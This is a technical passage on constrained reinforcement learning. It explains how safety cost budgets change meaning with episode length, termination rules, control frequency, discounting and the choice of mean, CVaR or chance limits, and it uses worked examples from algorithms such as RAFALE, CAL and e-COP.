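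If an episode ends when the agent succeeds, a fixed budget becomes looser per step as the agent improves, because its episodes get shorter. Under a budget of 25 unsafe steps, an untrained agent that wanders for the full 1,000 steps can be unsafe on 2.5% of them. Once it learns to finish in 100 steps, it can be unsafe on 25% of them.

Bad behaviour can also shorten an episode. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) models an outside observer who may stop the agent at any step. The probability of a stop is a logistic function of the costs so far, so it rises from near 0 towards 1 as they accumulate, and good behaviour can offset earlier mistakes. Under such a rule, a careless agent can meet a budget on total cost because its episode ends early. For example, an agent that is unsafe on 10 of its first 50 steps and is then stopped has a total cost of 10, which is within a budget of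 25 even though its cost rate is 20%.

When the first violation ends the episode, the total of an indicator cost can only be 0 or 1. The average total is therefore the probability of a violation, and the budget d becomes a limit on that probability.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, use this fact to turn a limit on risk into an ordinary cost constraint. They distinguish error states, such as an explosion in a chemical plant, from harmless endings. An episode has a cost of 1 if it ends in an error state and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected undiscounted cost equals the probability of an error. The designer sets a limit on that probability, and the agent maximises its return within that limit. The return can then measure only the plant's yield, so the designer doesn't have to express the harm of an explosion that may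 kill people in units of yield.

Ending an episode at the first violation also makes its length depend on the violation rate. Suppose the probability of a violation at each step, p, is 0.001 and the time limit is 1,000 steps. An agent that continues after violations averages 1 per episode. If the first violation ends the episode, the average is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 0.63, and the average length drops to about 632 steps. The pooled cost rate is 0.001 in both cases, so a lower total may be due to a new termination rule rather than a safer agent.

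A designer can also end the episode once its cost exceeds the budget. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proves that in deterministic environments this turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one with the same best policy, if the reward for being cut off is low enough. In stochastic environments, ending the episode this way is stricter than limiting the average cost. With d = 25 and an indicator cost, no episode can have more than 26 unsafe steps, whereas an average limit would allow 50 in every second episode if the others had none.

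To stay within budget in each episode, the agent needs to track the remaining budget and steps, and Sun and colleagues add both to the state. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same two quantities, along with contextual information, to set a ceiling on the cost of each action. A simple version would divide the remaining budget by the remaining steps. With a budget of 25 and 1,000 steps, the ceiling starts at 25/1,000 = 0.025. Halfway through, it is 20/500 = 0.04 if the agent has used 5, and 1/500 = 0.002 if it has used 24. This works only for graded costs, because with an indicator cost any ceiling below 1 forbids every unsafe step.

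In their experiments, Sun and colleagues also treat tasks with a positive budget as if the budget were zero, and end the episode at the first violation. They report that this works on most standard benchmarks, but it fails where the agent can't complete the task without some cost. Ending episodes early also makes learning harder, since the agent sees little beyond the area near its start.

*CaT* (2024), a method for legged robots, avoids this by making termination probabilistic. Each violation carries a probability of losing all future reward, and that probability grows with the violation's size relative to the largest recent ones. The robot keeps going after a violation, so it can learn to recover. The method has no episodic budget to rescale. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) applies CaT to catching a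 tumbling object and stopping its spin. It points out that the penalty for a hard impact arrives at the moment of impact. The agent can't make up for it by behaving well elsewhere in the episode, so it gains nothing by prolonging the episode. The drawback is that the designer no longer states directly how much cost is acceptable, and instead sets a maximum termination probability for each constraint.

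### Limits without an episode length

Some systems never finish. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, give the example of a battery-powered wireless transmitter that has to save power while keeping its average queue of waiting packets short. For such tasks the constraint can apply to the long-run average cost:

lim sup (1/n) E[c_0 + c_1 + … + c_(n−1)] ≤ q, as n goes to infinity

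The limit superior, or lim sup, is the highest level that the running average keeps coming back to, however long the system runs. The definition no longer contains T, so q is already a cost rate and needs no rescaling. *ACPO* (2023) applies this constraint in deep reinforcement learning. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) considers the average criterion more suitable than the discounted one for long or continuous operation, and develops a separate algorithm for tasks with finite episodes.

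The long-run average doesn't depend on what happens in any finite stretch of steps. An agent could be unsafe on each of its first million steps and never again. Its running average would fall to 2.5% after 40 million steps and keep falling towards zero, so the agent would satisfy any positive limit on the long-run average.

Burnetas and Kanavetas (2012), in *Adaptive Policies for Sequential Sampling under Incomplete Information and a Cost Constraint*, found a milder version of this. In their simulation, an experimenter repeatedly chose among four sources with costs of 3, 4, 8 and 10 per sample and an average budget of 5. With full information, the best average outcome within the budget is 3. The average outcome of one of their policies stayed above 3 for all 10,000 periods. They explain that a policy can do this by "borrowing", or overspending for a long time and relying on the infinite future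 to bring the average cost down. If the budget is real money due each period, they suggest requiring the limit to hold at every period n.

The stricter rule stops an agent from offsetting early unsafe steps with later safe ones, but it still lets earlier safe steps offset later unsafe ones. After 975 safe steps, an agent could be unsafe for 25 steps in a row without its average ever exceeding 2.5%. A designer who wants to prevent such bursts needs to limit the number of unsafe steps in every window of, say, 100 steps.

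Borrowing requires behaviour that changes over time, as it does while an agent is learning. A fixed policy that reacts only to the current state can't be set to act unsafely for a million steps and safely after that. In the systems that Singh and colleagues study, the average cost of such a policy settles at a level that doesn't depend on the starting state. Finite stretches still vary by chance. If violations are independent and each step has a 2.5% chance of one, about 95% of 1,000-step stretches contain between 15 and 35 violations.

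For the learning phase, Singh and colleagues track the accumulated excess, which is the total cost so far minus q times the number of steps. Their algorithm keeps the expected excess within a bound that grows roughly as n^(2/3). Going from 1,000 steps to a million multiplies that bound by 100, but divides the bound on excess per step by 10. The average therefore approaches its limit while the permitted number of extra violations keeps growing.

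### Steps and seconds

Episode length in steps also depends on how often the agent acts. Suppose a robot drives for 50 seconds and visits two hazards for half a second each. Doubling the control frequency has the following effect if the robot drives the same route:

| | 20 steps per second | 40 steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Episode length | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Unsafe steps | 20 | 40 |
| Cost rate | 2% | 2% |
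| Incidents | 2 | 2 |

The drive meets a budget of 25 steps at the lower frequency but exceeds it at the higher one. Under a rate limit or an incident budget, the result is the same at both frequencies. When the frequency doubles, a budget counted in steps needs to double too, and a per-step probability needs to roughly halve. If the per-step probability stays the same, a 5% chance of any violation in the episode becomes 9.75%, because there are twice as many steps on which one can occur.

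According to *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021), step duration in standard benchmark tasks built on the simulator MuJoCo ranges from 0.008 seconds for the one-legged Hopper to 0.05 seconds for a double pendulum. A budget of 25 unsafe steps therefore allows 0.2 seconds of unsafe behaviour in Hopper and 1.25 seconds in the double pendulum, while 1,000 steps last 8 seconds and 50 seconds respectively. Multiplying each step's cost by the step's duration, and stating the budget in seconds, stops the budget's meaning from depending on step duration.

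Incident counts can change if the old checking frequency was too low to catch every incident. A contact lasting 0.03 seconds may fall between two checks 0.05 seconds apart. In medicine the gaps are much longer. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) object in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* that most methods check safety only when a clinician makes a decision, although a patient may deteriorate in between. Their constraint sets a minimum probability that the patient stays in a safe state throughout treatment, so it doesn't depend on the number of decisions.

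The control frequency also affects what an agent can do. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) trained controllers with different decision intervals while the physics ran at a fixed, fine time step. The controllers covered nearly all the states from which safety was achievable, except at an interval of 0.5 seconds. Intervals of 0.1 to 0.15 seconds gave higher success rates than shorter or longer ones. Converting a budget to seconds preserves the limit when the frequency changes, but the limit may be easier or harder for the retrained agent to meet.

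## How discounting changes the budget

An episodic budget of 25 unsafe steps counts a violation on the last step the same as one on the first. A cost critic usually gives later violations less weight by multiplying the cost it expects t steps ahead by γ^t. With the common setting γ = 0.99, an unsafe step 100 steps ahead adds 0.37 to the critic's prediction, and one 500 steps ahead adds less than 0.01. The budget and the prediction are therefore in different units, although both are sums of the same step costs.

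Lim and Yoo (2026) point out in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* that a cost limit has to be on the same scale as the cost it limits. They also note that in many tasks the limit applies to an undiscounted sum over an episode, while their formal problem, like much of the theory, uses a discounted one. Discounting has practical advantages. If step costs are at most 1, a discounted sum can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), even in a task that never ends. Discounting also gives little weight to the distant future, which is hardest to predict.

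### Converting an episodic budget

Suppose an agent spends its whole budget evenly, so that the expected cost of every step is d/T. Its discounted cost over the episode is then

h = (d/T)(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1))

The bracket is a geometric series, which adds up to (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). The discounted budget is therefore

h = κd, where κ = (1 − γ^T) / ((1 − γ)T)

The conversion factor κ is the average weight that discounting gives to a step of the episode. It equals 1 when there is no discounting and falls as γ falls.

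In the running example, γ = 0.99, T = 1,000 and d = 25. Since 0.99^1000 is about 0.00004, κ is almost exactly 1/(0.01 × 1,000) = 0.1, and h is 2.5. A designer who skips the conversion and enters 25 as the discounted limit makes the constraint ten times looser. If the agent spreads its violations evenly, it can be unsafe on about 250 steps per episode.

For a given budget, each value of h is correct at only one value of γ. The table shows the correct h for a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps, and what happens if the designer tunes h = 2.5 at γ = 0.99 and then changes only γ.

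| γ | κ | Correct h for d = 25 | Evenly spread unsafe steps allowed by h = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 250 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 0.999 | 0.632 | 15.8 | 4.0 |
| 0.9999 | 0.952 | 23.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 25 | 2.5 |

Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 is routine when an agent needs to plan further ahead. In this example, it would reduce the number of unsafe steps allowed from 25 to about 4, even though the budget in the configuration file stays the same.

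### The effective horizon

The sum of all the discount weights, 1/(1 − γ), is the effective horizon. It measures roughly how many steps ahead the critic takes into account: 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. When an episode is several effective horizons long, γ^T is close to zero and

h ≈ (d/T)/(1 − γ)

*Feasible Actor-Critic* derives the same formula from a rate limit, assuming that violations occur uniformly over the episode. Its limit of 0.1 violations per step becomes a discounted budget of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10.

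With discounting, episode length affects the correct limit h mainly through the cost rate. If the rate stays at 2.5%, h should be 2.30 for 250 steps and 2.50 for both 1,000 and 4,000 steps. If the total cost stays at 25 instead, h should be 9.19 for 250 steps, 2.50 for 1,000 and 0.625 for 4,000. A designer who lengthens the episodes but keeps h at 2.5 is in effect limiting the rate. If violations are evenly spread, that limit allows 6.8 unsafe steps in 250, 25 in 1,000 and 100 in 4,000.

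Multiplying the discounted cost by 1 − γ makes this easier to see. *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2018) does this to simplify its mathematics. This scaling turns the discounted cost into a weighted average of the step costs, and the limit of 2.5 becomes 0.025, the cost rate. The normalised limit hardly changes with γ as long as episodes are much longer than the effective horizon. At γ = 0.999, a 1,000-step episode is only one effective horizon long, and the normalised limit drops to 0.0158.

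The effective horizon in seconds also depends on the control frequency. A horizon of 100 steps lasts 5 seconds at 20 steps per second, but only 2.5 seconds at 40. To keep the 5-second horizon at the higher frequency, the designer has to replace γ with its square root, about 0.995. The discounted budget for the same cost rate then doubles to about 5.

### When cost is not evenly spread

The conversion depends on when violations occur. Each policy in the next table is unsafe on 25 of 1,000 steps, so each just meets the episodic budget, but their discounted costs differ by a factor of about 18,000.

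| Timing of the 25 unsafe steps | Discounted cost at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| First 25 steps | 22.2 |
| Evenly spread | 2.5 |
| 25 steps in the middle | 0.16 |
| Last 25 steps | 0.0012 |

A discounted budget of 2.5 allows only 2 unsafe steps at the start of an episode. Their discounted costs add up to 1 + 0.99 = 1.99, and a third unsafe step would raise the total to 2.97. If all the violations come at the end, the same budget allows the last 633 steps to be unsafe, because their discounted costs add up to 2.497. A robot that starts next to a hazard may therefore fail after a brief contact, while one that is stuck in a hazard for the last 60% of the episode may pass.

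There is a general bound for any timing, provided that costs are never negative. The smallest weight in the episode is γ^(T−1), on the last step, so the discounted total is at least γ^(T−1) times the undiscounted one. Rearranged, this gives

undiscounted total ≤ discounted total / γ^(T−1)

In the running example, 0.99^999 is about 0.0000436, so dividing the discounted total by it multiplies that total by about 23,000. For a discounted cost of 2.5, the bound limits the number of unsafe steps to about 57,000, which is uninformative because the episode has only 1,000 steps. To guarantee a total of at most 25 using this bound, h would have to be about 0.0011, and a single unsafe step anywhere in the first 679 would exceed it. The factor cannot be lowered, because the bound is exact for a policy whose only violation is on the last step.

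The bound becomes useful when the effective horizon is at least as long as the episode. At γ = 0.999, the factor is 2.7, so a discounted budget of 9.2 guarantees a total of at most 25, although a policy that spreads its violations evenly can reach only about 14.5. However, the critic has to predict costs ten times further ahead, which usually makes its estimates noisier and slower to learn.

Variable episode lengths cause another error. In the section on episode length, policy A finishes in 100 steps, 5 of them unsafe, and policy B takes 1,000 steps, 20 of them unsafe. Both meet a total budget of 25. If violations are evenly spread, A's discounted cost is 3.2 and B's is 2.0, so A exceeds the converted limit of 2.5 even though it has fewer violations. This happens because the designer calculated κ for 1,000 steps, and A's episodes are far shorter.

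Some methods replace the finite total with an infinite discounted sum. Discounting the costs inside the episode understates the total, while including costs after its end overstates it. At a constant cost rate q, the infinite sum is q/(1 − γ) and the true total over T steps is qT, so the sum overstates the total only if T is less than the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) accordingly recommends a modest horizon and a γ close to 1, and describes its argument as heuristic. Safety Gym's episodes are ten effective horizons long at γ = 0.99, so at a constant cost rate the infinite sum is a tenth of the true total.

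### Discounting from the start or from every step

These examples all discount from the first step of the episode. An off-policy algorithm learns from a store of past experience, called a replay buffer, and often averages the critic's predictions over states from every part of an episode. This averaging changes which violations count most.

A cost at step t contributes to the prediction made at that step and to the predictions made at all earlier steps. If the critic stops counting at the time limit, the weight of this cost in the average over all T steps is

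(1 − γ^(t+1)) / ((1 − γ)T)

At γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, the weight is 0.001 for a violation on the first step and close to 0.1 for one after step 300. The policy that is unsafe on its last 633 steps now has an average of 63, far above the limit of 2.5. The limit is lenient at the start of the episode instead, where 79 unsafe steps in a row would pass. So even a correctly converted limit can let through very different behaviour depending on which states the algorithm averages over.

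If the system runs forever and has settled into a steady pattern, the expected cost is q at every future step, so the average prediction is exactly q/(1 − γ), even if violations come in clusters. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) defines its constraint as an average over such a steady distribution of states. Episodes with resets are only approximately steady, and a replay buffer also contains states that older policies visited.

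### RAFALE: a converted limit checked against real episodes

RAFALE, the algorithm that Li and colleagues propose, limits the undiscounted cost of an episode, but its actor, the network that chooses actions, relies on a critic with γ = 0.99 and compares the prediction with h = κd. The multiplier λ depends on measured episodes instead. Every 2,000 steps, the algorithm takes the average undiscounted cost C of up to ten recently completed episodes and computes

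e = κ(C − d)

It then adds a small multiple of e to λ. If the robot averages 35 violations against a budget of 25, the excess is 10 and e is 1. The factor κ converts the excess to the critic's scale without changing its sign, so λ rises only when real episodes are over budget. An error in the critic doesn't affect this comparison.

Li and colleagues call the conversion a "scale calibration" and say that it is not an unbiased estimate of the remaining budget. They also warn that ranking actions by discounted cost does not show that a policy meets the episodic budget, which is checked using the measured episodes.

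The value of h still matters, because RAFALE adds a quadratic penalty to the usual Lagrangian. In an ordinary Lagrangian, the term −λh is the same for every action and has no effect on which one the actor prefers. In RAFALE, the weight on cost is

max(0, λ + ρ(Q_c − h))

where Q_c is the critic's prediction and ρ = 0.1. Suppose Li and colleagues had used 25 instead of 2.5 on CarGoal, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a car-like robot drives to goals. They capped λ at 0.5 there. Even at the cap, the weight would have been zero until the critic predicted a cost of 20, which corresponds to about 200 unsafe steps per episode at a steady rate. With a higher cap, λ could have risen by 2.25 to compensate for the wrong limit.

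How the time limit is handled also affects the conversion. A critic learns by bootstrapping, meaning that its training target for one step includes its own prediction for the next. RAFALE sets that prediction to zero if the environment terminates, for instance when the robot falls over. If the episode runs out of time, RAFALE keeps the prediction, as though the episode continued. A robot with a steady 2.5% violation rate therefore gets a prediction of about 2.5 throughout the episode. If the critic stopped counting at the time limit, the prediction with 10 steps left would be 0.24, and the actor would appear to have ample room for violations.

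This leaves a mismatch, since κ covers only T steps and the critic's estimate also includes costs after them. At γ = 0.99 the difference is negligible. At γ = 0.999, κd is 15.8, but the critic would predict 25 for a robot that uses exactly its budget at an even rate. With ρ = 0.1, the cost weight would be 0.92 even after λ had fallen to zero, so the agent would be too cautious. For a critic that bootstraps past the time limit, (d/T)/(1 − γ) is the better conversion.

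RAFALE's average final cost was within budget on all seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks it was tested on. It was 20.7 on CarGoal, where the budget was 25, and between 0.3 and 5.4 on six speed-limit tasks, where the budget was 10. These results support the method as a whole but don't show whether κ in particular helped, because the ablations changed the form of the Lagrangian and the type of actor but kept the conversion.

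### CAL: a limit that depends on the critic

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, CAL, has no comparable check. It compares the critic's estimate with the limit both when it updates the policy and when it updates the multiplier. Wu and colleagues explain that even very inaccurate reward estimates can be useful if they rank actions correctly, but cost estimates have to be accurate in absolute terms because the multiplier update compares them with a fixed threshold.

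Discounting makes this requirement stricter. When κ is 0.1, a critic error of 0.5 corresponds to 5 unsafe steps per episode. Wu and colleagues found that a simple off-policy Lagrangian method seriously underestimated cost, because a policy that minimises a noisy estimate tends to choose actions whose cost the critic has underestimated. CAL therefore trains several critics and uses their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation. If the multiple and the standard deviation are both 0.5, this adds 0.25 to the estimate, which is equivalent to tightening the budget by 2.5 unsafe steps.

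To measure the critic's error, Wu and colleagues ran the current policy for 100 episodes and averaged the discounted costs. This is the right way to test the critic's accuracy, but it can't detect a limit in the wrong units, because an accurate discounted prediction of 2.5 would still be below an unconverted limit of 25.

When Li and colleagues reimplemented CAL for comparison, they used κ to convert its limits from 10 to 1 on the speed-limit tasks and from 25 to 2.5 on CarGoal. They list this conversion among their departures from CAL's released code. Results from the two versions may therefore reflect different limits even if both papers state the same budget. In the reimplementation, the critic's estimates also covered costs only up to the time limit on five tasks but included costs beyond it on the other two.

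The converted limits did not bring CAL's cost close to the budget. It averaged 12.3 on CarGoal, about half the budget, but 16.6 on Swimmer and 15.5 on HalfCheetah, where the budget was 10. Uneven timing, critic error and unfinished training could all contribute to these gaps. CAL has no step that compares the result with undiscounted episodes and corrects it.

### Estimating undiscounted cost directly

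An algorithm that uses undiscounted cost throughout needs no conversion. *e-COP* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2024) does this for tasks with a fixed episode length. It sums both reward and cost without discounting and applies the limit to the total cost of an episode. It estimates value separately for each step, so a prediction at step 190 of 200 covers only the remaining steps.

The policy also has to depend on time, because the best action in the same position can change with the number of steps left. Suppose a hazard lies between a robot and its goal. With 100 steps left, it may be better to look for a safe route, but with 5 steps left there may be no time for one. *e-COP* therefore updates a policy for each step, working backwards from the end of the episode. This is more work than training one policy for all steps.

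In tests on eight tasks with 200-step episodes, *e-COP* kept its average cost below every limit, often only slightly. It averaged 9.8 against a limit of 10 on two tasks and 49.7 against 50 on another. Several rivals designed for discounted problems came about as close to the limits on many tasks, though one, CPO, averaged 33.3 and 35.1 on two tasks with a limit of 25. Agnihotri and colleagues report each rival with the discount factor that worked best for it. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means the rivals had an extra setting to tune.

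In *RBGA*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) remove discounting from only part of the algorithm. They train robotic hands to pass or catch objects with a cost budget of 30 over 75 steps. During training, the algorithm chooses between an action from a fixed, previously trained policy and one from the policy it is improving. It checks whether each action's predicted future cost fits within the budget left in the episode. The formulas allow any γ, but the experiments use γ = 1 for both the remaining budget and the auxiliary critic that predicts future cost.

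The main reward and cost critics keep γ = 0.99. They need no converted limit, because the policy uses an ordinary Lagrangian whose multiplier depends on the measured cost of completed episodes. An undiscounted auxiliary critic is practical here because episodes are short, so it predicts cost over at most 75 steps. Short episodes also mean that conversion would have reduced the budget only moderately, to 21.2 (κ is about 0.71). However, undiscounted future cost depends strongly on how many steps remain. The auxiliary critic receives the state and action, so unless the time can be inferred from the state, it has to make the same prediction for a given hand position early and late in the episode.

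Lim and Yoo estimate the cost of an episode when complete episodes are hard to use. A graphics processor can run thousands of simulations in parallel, and the algorithm may update its policy after only a few steps of each. There may be no finished episodes by then, and any finished episode contains actions from older policies. Lim and Yoo therefore start groups of simulations at different points in the episode, so that 100 groups running 10 steps each cover a 1,000-step episode. Adding up the groups' average costs gives the estimate, which is undiscounted if γ = 1. A later group may still start from states that an older policy reached, so the method estimates this bias and tightens the limit to allow for it.

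### Separate discount factors for reward and cost

A designer can use separate discount factors for reward and cost, γ_r and γ_c, as *Feasible Actor-Critic* does in its conversion. Only γ_c enters κ, so raising γ_r to make the agent plan further ahead doesn't change the discounted budget. If the software uses one discount factor for both, raising it also rescales the budget.

When the discount factors for reward and cost differ, a policy can also earn a higher return by choosing when to take risks. Suppose a robot has a choice at each of 1,000 steps between a safe action, with no reward or cost, and a risky one, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. If both discount factors are 0.99 and the discounted budget is 2.5, timing makes no difference, because every schedule that uses the whole budget earns a discounted return of 2.5. Taking the risky action with probability 0.025 at every step is therefore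 as good as any other policy.

If the designer stops discounting the reward but keeps γ_c = 0.99, late violations add almost nothing to the discounted cost, while their rewards count in full. The extreme case in the timing example is then the optimal policy. It waits and takes the risky action on the last 633 steps, for a return of about 633, compared with 25 for the constant probability. If the designer instead discounts the reward with γ_r = 0.99 and sets an undiscounted cost budget of 25, the best policy takes the risky action on the first 25 steps. Its discounted return is 22.2, compared with 2.5 for the constant probability.

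A stationary policy follows the same rule at every step, as the constant probability does. When reward and cost share a discount factor, some stationary policy is optimal under fairly general conditions, though it may have to choose some actions at random. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2018) gives such conditions for problems with very large state spaces and unbounded rewards.

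Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz studied unequal discount factors in the 1990s. In *Constrained Markov decision models with weighted discounted rewards*, they showed that if at least one policy satisfies the constraints, there is an optimal policy that becomes stationary and deterministic after a finite number of steps. Before then, it may change from step to step and randomize, but the number of constraints limits how much it randomizes.

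The robot's choice illustrates this result if the robot faces it at every step forever, with γ_r = 0.9, γ_c = 0.99 and a discounted budget of 2.5. The best policy takes the risky action on the first two steps, takes it with probability 0.52 on the third, and takes the safe action from then on, for a return of 2.32. The best stationary policy takes the risky action with probability 0.025 at every step and has a return of 0.25.

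A problem that combines a discounted objective with an undiscounted requirement may have no optimal policy. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which an agent must eventually reach a target, but incurs a cost only when it leaves its starting state. Any fixed positive probability of leaving at each step ensures that the agent eventually reaches the target. Lowering that probability delays the cost and so reduces its discounted value, but if the probability is zero, the agent never leaves. A fixed time limit prevents the agent from postponing the cost indefinitely.

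Most deep reinforcement learning policies receive the current observation but not the time step, so they can't follow a schedule such as "wait for 367 steps, then take risks". They can approximate such a schedule if the observation reveals the time, for example through a falling battery level. Adding the number of remaining steps to the observation helps an agent manage an episodic budget, but it also makes a discounted budget easier to exploit.

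## Which quantity the limit applies to

A budget of 25 can mean several things even after a designer fixes the counting rule, the episode length and the discount factor. Cost varies between episodes because starting positions differ and both policies and environments may involve chance. The budget can therefore limit the cost of every episode, the average cost across episodes or the cost of only the worst episodes. It can also limit the cost at each moment within an episode.

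Let C be the total undiscounted cost of an episode, c_0 + c_1 + … + c_(T−1). The table lists six common limits. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines versions of the first, the third and the last two.

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Cost of each step | P(c_t ≤ w for every t) = 1 |
| Running total at every moment | P(c_0 + … + c_k ≤ d for every k) = 1 |
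| Total of every episode | P(C ≤ d) = 1 |
| Average of the worst fraction α of episodes | CVaR_α(C) ≤ d |
| Probability of going over budget | P(C > d) ≤ δ |
| Mean total | E[C] ≤ d |

P is the probability under the policy. Researchers call the first limit a per-step, instantaneous or peak constraint, the second an anytime constraint and the fifth a chance constraint. CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, which has the formula

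CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, from u = 1 − α to u = 1

where F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a fraction u of episodes do not exceed. For 100 recorded episodes and α = 0.1, this is simply the average of the ten most costly.

### Which limits imply which

If every step has a cost of at most w, an episode of T steps has a total cost of at most wT, but limiting the total to wT doesn't keep each step's cost below w. With a graded cost, w = 0.025 keeps the total for a 1,000-step episode to 25, but an episode can also total 25 because of a single step with a cost of 25. A per-step limit suits harm that can happen in a single moment, such as too much force on a joint. With an indicator cost, a per-step limit can only forbid all violations or allow them all.

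Wachi and colleagues also describe a per-step limit on the average cost, E[c_t] ≤ w_t, which is much weaker. If a robot is unsafe for the whole of 2.5% of its episodes and safe in all the others, its expected cost is 0.025 at every step, so it meets a limit of 0.025.

A limit on the running total at every moment implies the same limit on the final total. If costs are never negative, the two are equivalent, because the running total can't fall. They differ when a negative cost restores some of the budget. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) gives the example of a car whose cost is the fuel it burns and which can refuel at a negative cost. Suppose the tank holds 50 litres, and the route needs 60 litres before the first station, where the car would take on 30. The final total is 30, which is within the 50-litre limit, but the car runs out of fuel before it reaches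 the station.

A limit of 25 on the cost of every episode implies the same limit on CVaR, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. The CVaR limit implies the same limit on the mean, because the average over the worst tenth is at least as high as the average over all episodes. It also implies that at most 10% of episodes go over budget. If more than a tenth did, the worst tenth would all be over budget and would average more than 25.

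None of these implications holds in reverse, and neither a mean limit nor a chance limit implies the other. The hypothetical policies in the next table all have a mean cost of 25.

| Cost of an episode | Mean | CVaR_0.1 | P(C > 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 25 | 25 | 25 | 0% |
| 26 in about 96% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 25 | 26 | 96% |
| 100 in 25% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 25 | 100 | 25% |
| 1,000 in 2.5% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 25 | 250 | 2.5% |

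A 5% limit on the chance of exceeding the budget allows a policy that is sometimes unsafe for 1,000 steps but rules out one that regularly goes over by a single step. CVaR ranks these two policies in the opposite order because it accounts for how far an episode goes over budget.

### What a mean budget guarantees

Markov's inequality gives the guarantee that a mean budget provides for single episodes. Every episode that costs at least some threshold a adds at least a to the sum behind the average, and the others add at least zero. So aP(C ≥ a) ≤ E[C], or

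P(C ≥ a) ≤ E[C]/a

If the mean cost is 25, up to a quarter of episodes may have a cost of 100, or up to 2.5% may have a cost of 1,000. The table shows that either case can occur. At a = 25 the bound is 1, so a mean budget of 25 barely restricts how many episodes exceed 25.

By the same reasoning, a limit on the mean also limits the tail. CVaR_0.1, the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes, is at most ten times the overall mean, because those episodes can't cost more in total than all the episodes together. A mean of 25 therefore allows a CVaR_0.1 of up to 250. To guarantee a CVaR_0.1 of at most 25 by limiting the mean alone, the designer would have to lower the mean budget to 2.5. That may be far stricter than necessary, since a policy that costs exactly 25 in every episode already meets the tail limit.

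For an indicator cost and a = 1, the inequality becomes the bound from the section on episode length. If the mean cost is 0.05, the chance of any violation is at most 5%. Wachi and colleagues therefore call the expected limit a conservative approximation of the chance limit. The expected limit can rule out policies that meet the chance limit. For example, a robot that is unsafe for 20 steps in one episode out of 20 has a 5% chance of a violation but a mean cost of 1.

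### A gamble that meets the budget on average

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL*, show how a mean limit and a hard limit can lead to different choices. In their example, the budget is 0.5 and the agent chooses once between two actions. The first always costs 0.5 and gives a reward of 0.5. The second costs 0 or 1 with equal probability and gives a reward of 0.8. A mean limit allows the second action because its average cost is 0.5, but a hard limit rules it out because it can cost 1.

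The expected cost of the second action is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The action exactly meets a limit on the mean cost, so the agent takes it and earns 0.8. But half the episodes have a cost of 0, and the other half have a cost of 1, which is twice the budget.

In the setting that Chen and colleagues study, an episode ends as soon as its cost exceeds the budget, as a game ends when the player's health runs out. The gamble then earns its reward only half the time and is worth 0.4 on average, so the option with a certain cost of 0.5 is better. An algorithm designed for the mean limit would still choose the gamble, however long it trained, and would earn an average of 0.1 less per episode than it could.

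Ending an episode at the budget does not forbid violations. If the gamble's reward were 1.2, the gamble would be worth 0.6, and the agent would take it even though half its episodes would go over budget. McMahan and Zhu object to this formulation because the agent keeps the reward it earned before the violation, which can make unsafe actions worthwhile. A limit of P(C ≤ 0.5) = 1 excludes the gamble regardless of its reward. A CVaR_0.1 limit of 0.5 also excludes it, because the worst tenth of episodes have a cost of 1.

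Other work that Chen and colleagues discuss sets one hard limit on the total cost of all training episodes. This is looser than a limit on each episode. If 100 episodes share a total of 2,500 unsafe steps, two can be unsafe for all of their 1,000 steps and a third for 500, provided that the other 97 are safe.

### Why hard budgets require memory

Under a mean limit, the agent can act optimally using only the current state and the time step, if it may choose some actions at random. Under a hard limit, it must also track how much of the budget it has spent. McMahan and Zhu prove this with a small example, which the following numbers illustrate.

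An episode has two steps and a budget of 25. The first step costs 0 or 25 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. On the second step, the agent can do nothing or take a risky action that costs 25 and earns a reward of 10. An agent that remembers the first cost takes the risky action only if that cost was 0. Every episode then costs exactly 25, and the average return is 5.

An agent without this memory has to treat the two cases alike. If it ever takes the risky action, some of its episodes will have a cost of 50. To respect a hard limit, it must always do nothing, so it earns 0. We can make the reward it misses as large as we like by raising the reward for the risky action.

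Under a mean limit, the agent without memory can take the risky action half the time. Its mean cost is 12.5 + 12.5 = 25 and its average return is 5, the same as for the agent that remembers. But a quarter of its episodes cost 50 and a quarter cost nothing, and the mean doesn't show this variation. Tightening the mean budget doesn't solve the problem, because the agent keeps every episode within 25 only when the budget drops to 12.5, and at that budget its return is zero.

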